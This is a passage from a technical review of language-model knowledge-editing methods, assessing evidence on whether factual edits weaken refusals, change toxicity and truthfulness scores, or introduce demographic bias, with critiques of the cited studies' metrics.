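GRACE's specificity of 78% is therefore probably close to what the model would score without any edits, and is poor evidence of how well GRACE preserves knowledge. The check is inexact because Fang and colleagues' unedited Llama3-8B had an efficacy of only 7.9%, although it was tested without the chat formatting that *FisherEdit* uses. *FisherEdit* doesn't report GRACE's radius or explain the failure. One possible cause is that the test code adds a candidate answer to the prompt before measuring the answer's probability, so the last token is no longer the one whose vector GRACE stored.

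The LLaMA-2-7B results are thus better evidence of the drawbacks of small radii, even though they are older. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* similarly describes a general pattern in which editors that leave the original weights intact preserve other behavior well but slow the model down and handle large numbers of edits poorly.

Several newer editors try to improve the lookup. When WISE has more than one side copy, it must choose one for each input, and after 3,000 edits it chose correctly only about 60% of the time. Training each copy not to respond to edits stored in the others raised this to 88%. REPAIR, which *HoReN* (2026) uses as a baseline, also keeps several copies and compares each one's score with the original layer's. HoReN retrieves edits with a Hopfield network, a type of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a similar one. *MindBridge*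 (2025) proposes a memory that different models can share, and cites Wang and colleagues' finding that GRACE's generalization collapses.

### What these designs guarantee for refusals

When a dangerous request triggers no entry, GRACE and MELO, like SERAC, are guaranteed to return the original model's answer, including any refusal. WISE has the same guarantee for inputs below its threshold.

There is no such guarantee if the request triggers an entry. Suppose it falls inside the radius of the Gazi University edit. GRACE replaces the vector at the last token with one trained only to produce "Glasgow", which erases whatever the earlier layers had computed at that token about the danger of the request. The later layers can still use information about the request from the other tokens, so the model might refuse anyway, but it might also answer "Glasgow" or comply.

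The original model still writes the answer, which is an advantage over SERAC, but with MELO and WISE more than one edit acts on the model at a time. A MELO block can contain a batch of 100 edits, and all of them affect the response. With WISE, the request passes through a matrix that contains every edit in the side copy, so small effects on refusal could add up as they can with MEMIT.

The high specificity on random questions suggests that such captures are rare, but those questions included no dangerous requests. Chat models also raise a problem that GRACE's original experiments did not cover. Their prompts normally end with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn and is where GRACE would compare vectors. Vectors at that marker might be closer together for unrelated requests than vectors at ordinary words. Researchers would have to measure in each model whether they are close enough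 to cause false captures.

The papers that introduced GRACE, MELO and WISE report no tests of refusal, toxicity or demographic bias. The GRACE and MELO teams used court documents from FairLex, a benchmark for fairness in legal text processing, but measured only accuracy. Hartvigsen and colleagues warn that someone could use an editor to make a model more hateful. They point out that GRACE's codebook makes this easier to trace, because an auditor can inspect what each entry does and delete it. WISE merges its edits into a shared matrix, so an auditor can't inspect and delete them one by one.

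## Refusals and toxicity after factual edits

An editor's design can suggest how much it might harm refusals, but measuring the harm requires testing edited models, which two studies have tried to do. Suresh and Hariharan edited four models with AlphaEdit and tested them on XSTest, a refusal benchmark. Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had tested five other editors on ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, which they treat as safety benchmarks. Both studies conclude that factual edits weaken safety, but most of the large changes they report occurred in models that had also lost much of their general ability.

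Both used ordinary factual edits. Edits with deliberately harmful content can also weaken refusals, a separate risk that *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) addresses.

### What the three benchmarks measure

The XSTest benchmark tests refusals directly. It mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and a model scores well only if it refuses the first kind and answers the second. *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, is mainly about the harmless requests. In its experiments, one version of Llama 2 did not explain how to blow up a balloon and responded that the question was "not meaningful", while another answered readily. The paper attributes such false refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

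*ToxiGen* (2022) describes a collection of more than 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, with equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each group. Much of the toxicity is implicit, and people took 90.5% of the machine-written examples they saw for human writing. The dataset is meant for training and testing hate-speech detectors, and Li and colleagues likewise had the edited model classify each statement. This measures whether a model can recognize hateful text. It doesn't test refusals, because a model could classify every statement correctly and still write a hateful one when a user asks for it.

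*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for common misconceptions with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in areas such as health and law. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected if models learn false answers by imitating human text. A lower score after editing would be worrying, but it would not show whether the model still refuses to help make a nerve agent.

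### XSTest scores after AlphaEdit edits

Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest before editing and after every 1,000 edits, up to 10,000. They checked whether the model was right to answer or refuse each prompt. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Edits | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
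| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7,000–10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Llama3-8B scored as well after 5,000 edits as before editing, but its score had fallen to 0.33 by 6,000. The other three models started near that level, so their scores had little room to fall. This is unsurprising for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which had no refusal training. Suresh and Hariharan don't specify whether their Llama models were the chat versions, but the scores suggest that only Llama3-8B was.

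The repeated score of 0.33 is what a model gets if it responds in the same way to every prompt. Suppose that half the prompts are dangerous and that a model refuses all of them, dangerous or not. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's refusals that were right) with recall (the share of the dangerous prompts that it refused). For refusals, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}\approx0.67.$$

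The model never answers, so its F1 for answers is zero and the average of its two F1 scores is 0.33. A model that answers everything gets the same average.

Suresh and Hariharan don't report the mix of prompts or how they averaged F1, but their other results support this explanation. The same 0.33 appears dozens of times in their scores for sentiment, paraphrase, grammar and inference, all tasks in which a model can end up giving every input the same label.

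All four models end up with similar XSTest scores because they all reached the level of a constant response, and three of them had almost no ability to lose. The similarity therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that abilities like the one XSTest measures may be less sensitive to editing than factual knowledge.

### Too few refusals or too many

A lower XSTest score can mean that a model has become more dangerous or merely less useful. Suppose a test has 100 dangerous and 100 harmless prompts. Model A answers all the harmless prompts but also 40 of the dangerous ones. Model B refuses all the dangerous prompts but also 40 of the harmless ones. Both score 0.79, the same as Llama3-8B after 4,000 edits.

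The score of 0.33 is just as ambiguous. After 6,000 edits, Llama3-8B might have been complying with every request, refusing every request, or writing nonsense. If the scoring code looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", it would count a string of random words as compliance, even though they wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

Edited models may produce nonsense. Much of the text that Suresh and Hariharan's edited models wrote on CounterFact was incoherent, because of either the edits or a bug. After Li and colleagues applied 10,000 edits with older editors, the models responded to any input with empty strings or random characters, which contain neither refusals nor dangerous help.

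Suresh and Hariharan report only a combined score for dangerous and harmless prompts. Their abstract describes a loss of refusal behavior, but the same numbers would result if the model had started refusing everything. Reporting the two refusal rates separately would resolve most of this ambiguity, and reading a sample of the responses would show whether they made sense.

### Selective or general damage

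Damage is selective if a model's refusals change while its other abilities stay intact, and general if everything gets worse together. Selective damage is the greater safety concern because a model that has lost only its refusals would pass the usual tests and could give competent instructions for something dangerous. Users will soon notice if a model is badly broken, and it probably couldn't give such instructions.

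Distinguishing the two requires comparing XSTest scores with scores on tests unrelated to safety. The table shows this comparison for Llama3-8B, the only one of the four models with a high XSTest score before editing.

| Test | 0 edits | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
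| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Performance on BoolQ collapsed along with XSTest over the same 1,000 edits, and MRPC fell to about the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, which has no obvious connection to safety, so the simplest explanation is that the edits damaged something all three tasks need, such as the ability to follow an instruction and choose between two responses.

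However, the model still had some of its abilities after 6,000 edits. Its MMLU score was 0.42, well above the 0.10 it would get by always choosing the same one of four options, and it still classified most film reviews correctly. If its XSTest score of 0.33 means that it complied with everything, it may have kept enough knowledge to give some harmful help. This is much less likely by 10,000 edits, because its MMLU score had fallen almost to 0.10.

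The smaller drop in the first 3,000 edits may matter more in practice, because AlphaEdit otherwise works well in that range. XSTest fell from 0.84 to 0.70, while MMLU stayed at about 0.60 and BoolQ and SST fell by only 0.05 and 0.04, which is consistent with selective damage.

The drop in the refusal score is weak evidence, though. The score climbed back to 0.84 over the next 2,000 edits while MMLU and BoolQ continued to fall, and there is no obvious reason why more editing should repair refusals. The scores come from a single series of edits and have no margins of error. If the test used only about 100 prompts, a change of about 12 points could be chance. Other abilities also dipped and recovered. For example, the score for judging grammar (CoLA) fell from 0.82 at 2,000 edits to 0.64 at 3,000, then rose to 0.76 at 4,000.

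Suresh and Hariharan didn't run XSTest on models edited with MEMIT or with the projector switched off, so even if the dip is real, AlphaEdit's constraint might have caused it, reduced it or made no difference.

### The 2024 tests of truthfulness and toxicity

Li and colleagues applied CounterFact edits one at a time to the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran safety tests on models edited with ROME, MEMIT, MEND, PMET and KN. PMET is a variant of MEMIT, and KN (knowledge neurons) changes individual neurons that appear to be responsible for a fact.

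The safety results include neither SERAC nor GRACE. GRACE is in the general tests, where Llama2-7B's MMLU score fell from 45.9% to zero after 100 edits. That result is hard to believe because GRACE preserved practically all unrelated answers in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the setup was probably faulty.

The next table gives the results for the chat version of Llama2-7B, in percent, along with MMLU scores from the same paper.

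| Editor | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| ROME | 20 | 29.1 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| ROME | 50 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| PMET | 100 | 29.6 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| KN | 10 | 22.8 | 43.3 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety, but their table gives little support for this. After 20 edits with ROME, scores on the two tests had fallen by 1 and 3 points, which could be due to chance, since the tests have 817 and 940 items. After 50 edits, the TruthfulQA score had dropped by 5 points, but the model had also lost much of its general knowledge.

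The paper also describes its experiments as a study of how edited models handle malicious prompts. Neither benchmark contains requests for dangerous help, so the results don't directly measure refusals.

#### Why some scores rose in damaged models

After 100 edits with ROME, the chat model scored almost as well on both safety tests as the unedited model, although its MMLU score was close to zero. Some safety scores improved. In the base version of Mistral-7B, ROME lowered the MMLU score from 62.3% to zero but raised the ToxiGen score from 42.5% to 56.7%. Li and colleagues suggested that such increases come from severe disruption of the model's knowledge.

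This can happen because the tests were scored differently. For MMLU, the model had to write an answer, so a model that produced nothing got zero. For TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, the evaluation code picked whichever possible answer the model assigned the highest probability. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence assigns some probability to each answer, so the code always records an answer, and it is sometimes right.

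On ToxiGen, the badly damaged models often scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if 43.3% of the test statements had one label, 56.7% had the other, and each model always chose the same label. Mistral-7B scored 42.5% before editing, already close to the lower figure, so the apparent improvement probably means that the model switched from mostly giving one answer to always giving the other.

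All four unedited models scored below 56.7% on ToxiGen, the accuracy a program would get by always giving the more common label. Because they started so low, ToxiGen could hardly have shown a loss of ability after editing. Li and colleagues also did not measure how toxic the edited models' own writing was.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem. The base Llama2-7B model scored 25.2% before editing, and models that KN had destroyed still scored about 23% to 24%. A damaged model can also gain points because it may lose the misconceptions that a working model has learned from human text.

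A broken model's score can also depend on how it broke. In the zsRE test by Ikram and colleagues, the Llama model that MEMIT broke kept its TruthfulQA score, but the one MEND broke scored zero.

#### A possible case of selective damage

After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat model's TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score barely changed. The base model's TruthfulQA score fell from 25.2% to 19.2%, lower than any destroyed model's score, but its MMLU score fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. A general collapse doesn't explain this well, since it would have pushed TruthfulQA scores towards 23% or 24%, not below them.

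One possible reason is that every CounterFact edit inserts a false statement. A hundred of them might make a model more inclined to choose false answers on other subjects. Ikram and colleagues' results with AlphaEdit are compatible with this. TruthfulQA scores fell by 9 points after 3,000 CounterFact edits but by less than 1 point after 3,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of facts from Wikidata. However, the CounterFact edits also damaged math and instruction following more, so the falsehoods may not be the cause.

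The drop in truthfulness after MEMIT edits could also have been an early sign of the model's general collapse. The base model's score on grade-school math had fallen from 14.4% to 9.9%, and by 500 edits it scored zero on every general test. Applying equal numbers of true and false edits to the same model would help separate the two explanations.

Some of the paper's safety figures also appear to be wrong. On the base Llama2-7B, the safety scores for PMET and ROME match to within 0.01 percentage points at all six edit counts from 1 to 100. But after 100 edits, the model scored 45.9% on MMLU with PMET and 0.1% with ROME. One set of safety scores is probably an accidental copy of the other.

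### Editors without a refusal test

Nobody appears to have published a refusal test of the newer penalty-based editors. *FisherEdit* and the CrispEdit paper come closest by testing instruction following, but a model can obey a word limit and still comply with a dangerous request. Kwon and colleagues, who varied the protected sample, didn't test refusals either.

The same is true of recent work on memory-based editors. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) compares GRACE, WISE and AlphaEdit on zsRE and MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) introduces RILKE, which changes a model's internal vectors only if the input is similar enough to a stored edit. The similarity threshold is 0.9, so most dangerous requests should be unaffected. The paper tests general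 ability with MMLU after 1,000 edits, but MMLU does not measure how the model responds when a dangerous request does activate an edit.

A standard refusal benchmark such as XSTest might miss that problem, because few of its prompts are likely to match a stored correction about a university or a ship. A useful test of memory-based editors would also need dangerous requests about the edited subjects. Ordinary refusal prompts would be enough to test MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the penalty-based editors, which change weights that every prompt uses.

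## Demographic bias after factual edits

Researchers have tested edited models for demographic bias even less often than for refusals. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment so far in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They edited biographical facts in five language models and measured whether the edits did more damage for some groups of people than for others.

All three editors in the study already had some protection against side effects. Norm-bounded fine-tuning caps how far the weights can move, MEND learns to leave the model's answers to random questions unchanged, and MEMIT penalizes changes to a layer's outputs for Wikipedia text.

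### The Seesaw-CF dataset

Halevy and colleagues built a dataset called Seesaw-CF, with 3,516 edits to five properties: field of work, citizenship, native language, place of birth and gender. The edits contain no stereotypes. After each one, the dataset provides up to three kinds of test:

- **Other people.** One edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, a mathematician, from Dutch to English. The model should still give English as Barack Obama's mother tongue.
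- **Other properties of the same person.** Another edit changes the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge from male to female. The model should still name the right field of work.
- **Open-ended text.** The model writes freely about the edited person, and raters look for sexism, xenophobia and other flaws.

For the first test, Halevy and colleagues selected up to 100 men and 100 women from Wikidata for each edit. They used Wikidata's ethnic-group labels to sort these people by race and region of origin.

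The edit's new answer is already correct for the people in this test, whereas CounterFact's neighborhood prompts cover subjects that share the old answer. Halevy and colleagues reasoned that the edit should be least likely to damage the facts tested here, since it pushes the model towards the correct answer.

### Measuring a change in confidence

Let $p_i$ be the edit's old answer and $p_j$ the new one, which is correct for the test person $s'$. The model's confidence is

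$$D=P(p_j\mid s')-P(p_i\mid s'),$$

and the score is the change in confidence, $D_d=D_{\text{post}}-D_{\text{pre}}$, averaged over a group.

In a hypothetical example, before the Stieltjes edit the model gives "English" a probability of 0.60 for Obama and "Dutch" 0.05, so $D_{\text{pre}}=0.55$. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10, so $D_{\text{post}}=0.40$ and $D_d=-0.15$. CounterFact's comparison would not detect this drop, because "English" is still the more likely answer.

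A negative score means that the model's confidence in a correct answer has fallen. A positive score can also be a sign of serious damage, although Halevy and colleagues treat it as harmless. If an edit changes one man's gender to female and the model then calls everyone female, its confidence rises for every woman in the test. The test includes only people who share the new answer, so it excludes the men the model now gets wrong.

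### Results for three editors

The table gives the scores for GPT-J by racial group. An asterisk marks a drop that Halevy and colleagues found statistically significant, and a dash means the group had no test subjects.

| Property and editor | White | Black | Latino | Jewish | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | −0.02* | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01* | −0.03* | 0.01 |
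| Citizenship, MEND | −0.03* | −0.10* | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.22* | −0.03 |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | −0.01* | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Language, fine-tuning | −0.05* | −0.02* | 0.02 | −0.01* | 0.00 | −0.05* |
| Language, MEND | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language, MEMIT | −0.02* | −0.04* | 0.03 | −0.01* | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Birthplace, fine-tuning | −0.12* | −0.10* | −0.07* | −0.12* | −0.03 | – |
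| Birthplace, MEND | −0.15* | −0.13* | −0.08* | −0.16* | −0.01 | – |
| Birthplace, MEMIT | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |

Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models become less confident about Asian and African people in particular. On GPT-J, the clearest support comes from MEND's citizenship edits, which lowered confidence by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, but by only 0.02 for people from North America.

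The other results fit that conclusion much less well, since the group that loses most depends on the editor and the property edited. After birthplace edits with fine-tuning or MEND, scores fell much more for white and Jewish people than for East Asian people. After language edits with MEMIT, scores fell most for people of Western European origin (−0.08), followed by those of Middle Eastern (−0.07) and Eastern European (−0.06) origin, while scores for people of South Asian origin rose by 0.08.

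The edits affected confidence about equally for men and women. MEND's citizenship edits lowered it by 0.096 for men and 0.083 for women, and the gaps for the other properties and editors were similar or smaller.

Edits to field of work hardly changed any score, but gender edits changed them greatly. With MEND, confidence rose by 0.89 to 0.98 in every racial group. The most likely reason is that the model began giving the edit's new gender to everyone, as in the imagined example. Halevy and colleagues instead write that gender edits reduce confidence in the genders of Black, Asian and other groups, but their own scores for GPT-J contradict this. One of their tables shows drops for MEMIT, but two others show positive scores for the same experiment, so the minus signs are probably a mistake.

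### MEMIT on five models

Halevy and colleagues then applied MEMIT to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They counted the combinations of group and property for which confidence fell.

| Model | Race (of 30) | Region (of 35) | Gender (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 2-chat | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Mistral-instruct | 10 | 9 | 3 |

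Mistral-instruct looks the worst by number of drops, but the counts don't measure the size of each drop. On the four newer models, the largest statistically significant drop was 0.014, and most were below 0.005. GPT-J had fewer drops, but they were as large as 0.08.

Such tiny changes could mean that MEMIT barely affected other people's facts in these models, or that the models gave the candidate answers almost no probability to begin with, as Phi-3 did in Suresh and Hariharan's tests. Halevy and colleagues report the changes in confidence but not the starting levels, so there is no way to tell which.

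### Changing one property and damaging another

In the second kind of test, the model is right if the correct answer is the most likely candidate. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in percent, for the pairs of properties that changed most.

| Edited property → tested property | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → field of work | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Birthplace → field of work | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
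| Citizenship → field of work | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Field of work → citizenship | 28 | 27 | 11 | 20 |

Fine-tuning did the least damage, but Halevy and colleagues found in a spot check that it often failed to make the edit. Accuracy on gender itself stayed between 98% and 100% no matter what they edited.

MEMIT did more damage on three of the newer models. After gender edits, accuracy on field of work fell by 32 points on Llama 2, 31 on Mistral and 33 on Mistral-instruct. It fell by only 6 points on Llama 2-chat, but without the starting accuracy we can't tell whether that model was robust or its accuracy was already low.

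Halevy and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence of strong gender and nationality bias. Accuracy alone can't establish that. Changing DuBridge's field from physics to nursing would suggest a stereotype, but accuracy would count a change from physics to chemistry as the same error. To find a bias, researchers would need to compare the fields the model gave after male-to-female edits with those it gave after female-to-male edits.

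A simpler explanation is that any edit might damage other facts about the person, because the value that MEMIT changes also carries those facts. Edits to field of work, which is not a demographic trait, lowered GPT-J's accuracy on citizenship by 8 points with MEMIT and 17 with MEND. Gender edits did more damage than this on GPT-J, but birthplace edits on Llama 2 and citizenship edits on Mistral lowered accuracy on field of work more than gender edits did.

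The dataset has about 100 to 200 prompts per edit for this test but only one wording for field of work, so many of the prompts may be about people other than the edited person.

### Human ratings of generated text

For the third test, three US-based raters compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They scored each flaw 1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference.

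After gender edits, the average score for sexism was 0.51. After citizenship edits, the averages were 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism. All five increases were statistically significant, while edits to field of work produced no significant increase in any flaw.

Some of the texts were dehumanizing. After an edit changed the gender of the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow, the model described Schawlow as "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues warn that such edits could lead models to write degrading text about transgender women, who would actually need these corrections.

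However, the ratings can't show that editing made the model more sexist. Most of the gender edits changed men into women, and the raters' definition of sexism covers negative statements about women, stereotyped professions for women and too much attention to women's family lives. A text about a man is unlikely to contain any of these, so the score would rise even if the edit only exposed a bias the model already had. Most of the citizenship edits likewise replaced a European country with one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa, which gives the model more opportunity for xenophobia.

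A fairer comparison would use the unedited model's texts about real women in physics. If those were less sexist, the edit would have increased the bias rather than just revealed it. The reference to a cat suggests that editing causes some of the damage, since an unedited model would be unlikely to write that about a woman in physics.

Halevy and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate 59,520 pairs. Its ratings showed a similar rise in xenophobia after MEMIT edits (0.19) but almost none in sexism (0.005). The sexism figure is an average over edits to all properties, so it could easily hide a large effect of gender edits.

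### What an average specificity score hides

An ordinary specificity score has the same weakness. Suppose a test has 900 prompts about Europeans and 100 about Africans, and the unedited model answers 80% of each correctly. Editor A lowers accuracy to 76% in both groups. Editor B lowers it to 79% for Europeans and 49% for Africans. (These numbers are invented too.) Both editors end up with a specificity of 76%, because the overall change is the average of the group changes $\Delta_g$, weighted by each group's share of the prompts $w_g$:

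$$\sum_g w_g\Delta_g = 0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times(-31)=-4\ \text{points}.$$

If 1% of the prompts were about Africans, a 31-point loss on those prompts would lower the average by only 0.3 points. This is a realistic concern for CounterFact, since Halevy and colleagues note that its human subjects are mostly white men.

Gains in one group can also offset losses in another. MEND's citizenship edits raised the model's confidence by 0.06 for people of Eastern European and Middle Eastern origin but lowered it by 0.28 for people of East Asian origin.

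The KL divergence, a more sensitive measure that Liu and colleagues use as a baseline in their study of specificity scores, would detect the model's weaker preference for "English" in the Obama example. But averaging it over all prompts could still hide differences between groups, so researchers have to report each group separately and include enough people in each. With only 100 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a moderate loss could be mistaken for chance variation.

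Averages also weight all errors equally, so placing a football club in the wrong city counts the same as calling a physicist a cat.

### Weaker knowledge and the choice of test subjects

A real difference between groups can arise even when the editor treats them the same, because models have more information about some people than others. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models on thousands of people and products. Among gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models recognized those with careers in the US more often than those with careers outside the English-speaking world.

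Weakly stored facts might be easier to disturb, which would explain larger losses for less familiar groups. But the confidence score could also produce the opposite pattern. Suppose an edit halves every probability. A hypothetical group that starts at 0.60 would lose 0.30, while one that starts at 0.10 would lose only 0.05. The drop would be six times as large for the better-known group, even though confidence fell by half for both. This might be why white people had larger drops than East Asian people after birthplace edits.

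Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* by testing only facts the model had answered correctly before the update. They called a fact popular if many other facts share its answer, as with citizenship of a large country. In all four models they tested, popular facts were more likely than less popular ones to become wrong after an update to a connected fact. They used LoRA fine-tuning, so constrained editors may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that poorly known facts are more fragile.

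Model knowledge is also not consistently weaker for the same demographic group. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) found that GPT models recalled actresses less reliably than actors but female Nobel laureates more reliably than male ones. The female laureates also had far more search results than the male laureates. A study of gender bias could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which list of people it used.

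The choice of test subjects is a particular problem for Seesaw-CF's results on race. The dataset's possible citizenships include 77 from Europe but only six from Asia and two from Africa. The large drop in confidence after MEND edits for people of African origin may therefore reflect something peculiar to those two countries. Halevy and colleagues also found that edited models kept most of their confidence in facts about citizens of North American countries, whatever their race, which suggests that country matters more than race.

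Wikidata's ethnicity labels add another distortion. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found that only 1.2% of Wikidata's 6.5 million entries on people state an ethnicity, and that the omissions are probably not random. African American was the most common label, at 22% of those stated.

Seesaw-CF's scores suggest that people with race labels are unusual. After MEMIT's birthplace edits, GPT-J's confidence rose by about 0.05 for both men and women, but by between 0.06 and 0.14 in each of the five racial groups. An average over everyone should fall between the group averages. Unless Halevy and colleagues weighted the two sets of averages differently, confidence must have risen less on average for people without a race label than for those with one.

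Race and occupation are also hard to separate. According to *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikidata, white people make up 37% of the human entries but 84% of the scientists. A comparison between white and Black subjects may therefore partly be a comparison between scientists and people in other occupations.

A better test would match people by country, occupation and the model's starting confidence, then compare how often correct answers about each group became wrong after editing. If a gap remained, it would be much stronger evidence that editing harms one group more than another.

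### Editors without a fairness test

Nobody appears to have published a test of demographic bias after ordinary factual edits with AlphaEdit, SERAC, GRACE or any of the 2026 editors. Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit on a range of other abilities, as did Kwon and colleagues, but neither team included a fairness benchmark.

*Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024) comes closest to addressing demographic bias after factual edits. It covers SERAC, MEND and MEMIT, but its edits are meant to remove stereotypes, so it doesn't show how a factual edit, such as correcting a person's birthplace, affects bias.

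AlphaEdit is worth testing for demographic bias because its protection may be uneven. If names from a country that Wikipedia covers poorly produce keys mainly in the directions AlphaEdit leaves free for edits, facts about people from that country would get little protection and might suffer more of the side effects. For SERAC and GRACE, the test should check whether the lookup confuses some groups' names more often than others', since a name that triggers the wrong edit leads to a wrong answer about that person.

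Seesaw-CF could test all of these editors with few changes. It would need to include people who share each edit's old answer, so that a model that labels everyone female would fail. Researchers would also need to apply thousands of edits before testing. Halevy and colleagues describe the effects of individual edits, but AlphaEdit's worst damage to other abilities appeared only after several thousand edits.

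## Whether facts and dispositions can be separated

Suppose that a careful test finally showed a constrained editor leaving refusals and bias alone. An obvious argument would follow. The editor changed thousands of facts, the model's dispositions stayed as they were, so the model must store the two separately. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what "separately" means, and there are at least three possibilities:

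- **By input.** Something can tell the prompts that an edit should affect from the prompts that call for a refusal.
- **By activation direction.** Factual text and dangerous requests produce keys that point in different directions, so a change to $W$ can act on one and miss the other.
- **By sensitivity.** Some changes to the weights alter the model's factual answers but barely alter the probabilities of the words it refuses with.

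### Separation by input

SERAC doesn't change the base model's weights, so it would preserve the model's refusals even if facts and refusals were stored in exactly the same weights. Its success shows that a classifier can distinguish a question about Gazi University from a request for a nerve agent, which a keyword search could also do. SERAC also changed a chatbot's opinions in the ConvSent experiment, so it works on some dispositions as well as on facts, and its success isn't evidence that the two differ.

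GRACE and WISE are slightly more informative because they use the model's own activations to decide whether an edit applies. When they work, the edited prompts and the unrelated ones must produce different activations. But they distinguish one fact from another in the same way, and that doesn't show that a model stores facts about Ankara's university separately from facts about its football club. Different activations therefore don't show that facts and dispositions are stored separately either.

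### Separation by activation direction

The measured factual keys and refusal keys are not exactly orthogonal. If they were, an editor could rewrite every fact without changing the layer's output for any dangerous request. Liu and colleagues note that the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ normally has full rank, which means that the sampled Wikipedia keys span the whole space. Every refusal key is then a weighted sum of Wikipedia keys, and every nonzero weight change alters the output for at least one Wikipedia key.

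Full rank does not measure how much the keys overlap, though. Wikipedia keys could have large components in a few hundred directions and tiny ones in the other 14,000. Refusal keys could then lie mostly in those other directions, and the two sets of keys would be approximately separate.

How useful that is depends on the number of edits. If ROME had no protected sample and simply made the smallest change, an edit with key $k$ and target value $v$ would shift the output for a refusal key $h$ by

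$$(v-Wk)\,\frac{k^\top h}{\|k\|^2}.$$

If the two keys are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.02, the refusal key receives 2% of the edit, which is probably harmless. After 2,000 such edits, the total would be about 0.9 times one full edit ($0.02\times\sqrt{2000}$) if the edits pushed the output in unrelated directions, and 40 times one full edit if they all pushed it the same way.

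A sample with fewer tokens than the layer has directions also guarantees an exact null space in any model, even an untrained one. For example, 5,000 tokens can occupy at most 5,000 directions, so in a layer with 14,336 they leave at least 9,336 free. Perfect protection of a small set of refusal prompts therefore doesn't show that an editor protects refusal in general, unless the editor also preserves refusals of requests outside the set.

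### Changing safety while protecting knowledge

Better evidence about directions comes from work on the reverse problem, where researchers change a model's safety behavior and try to hold its general abilities fixed. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* with NSPO, a method that borrows AlphaEdit's projection.

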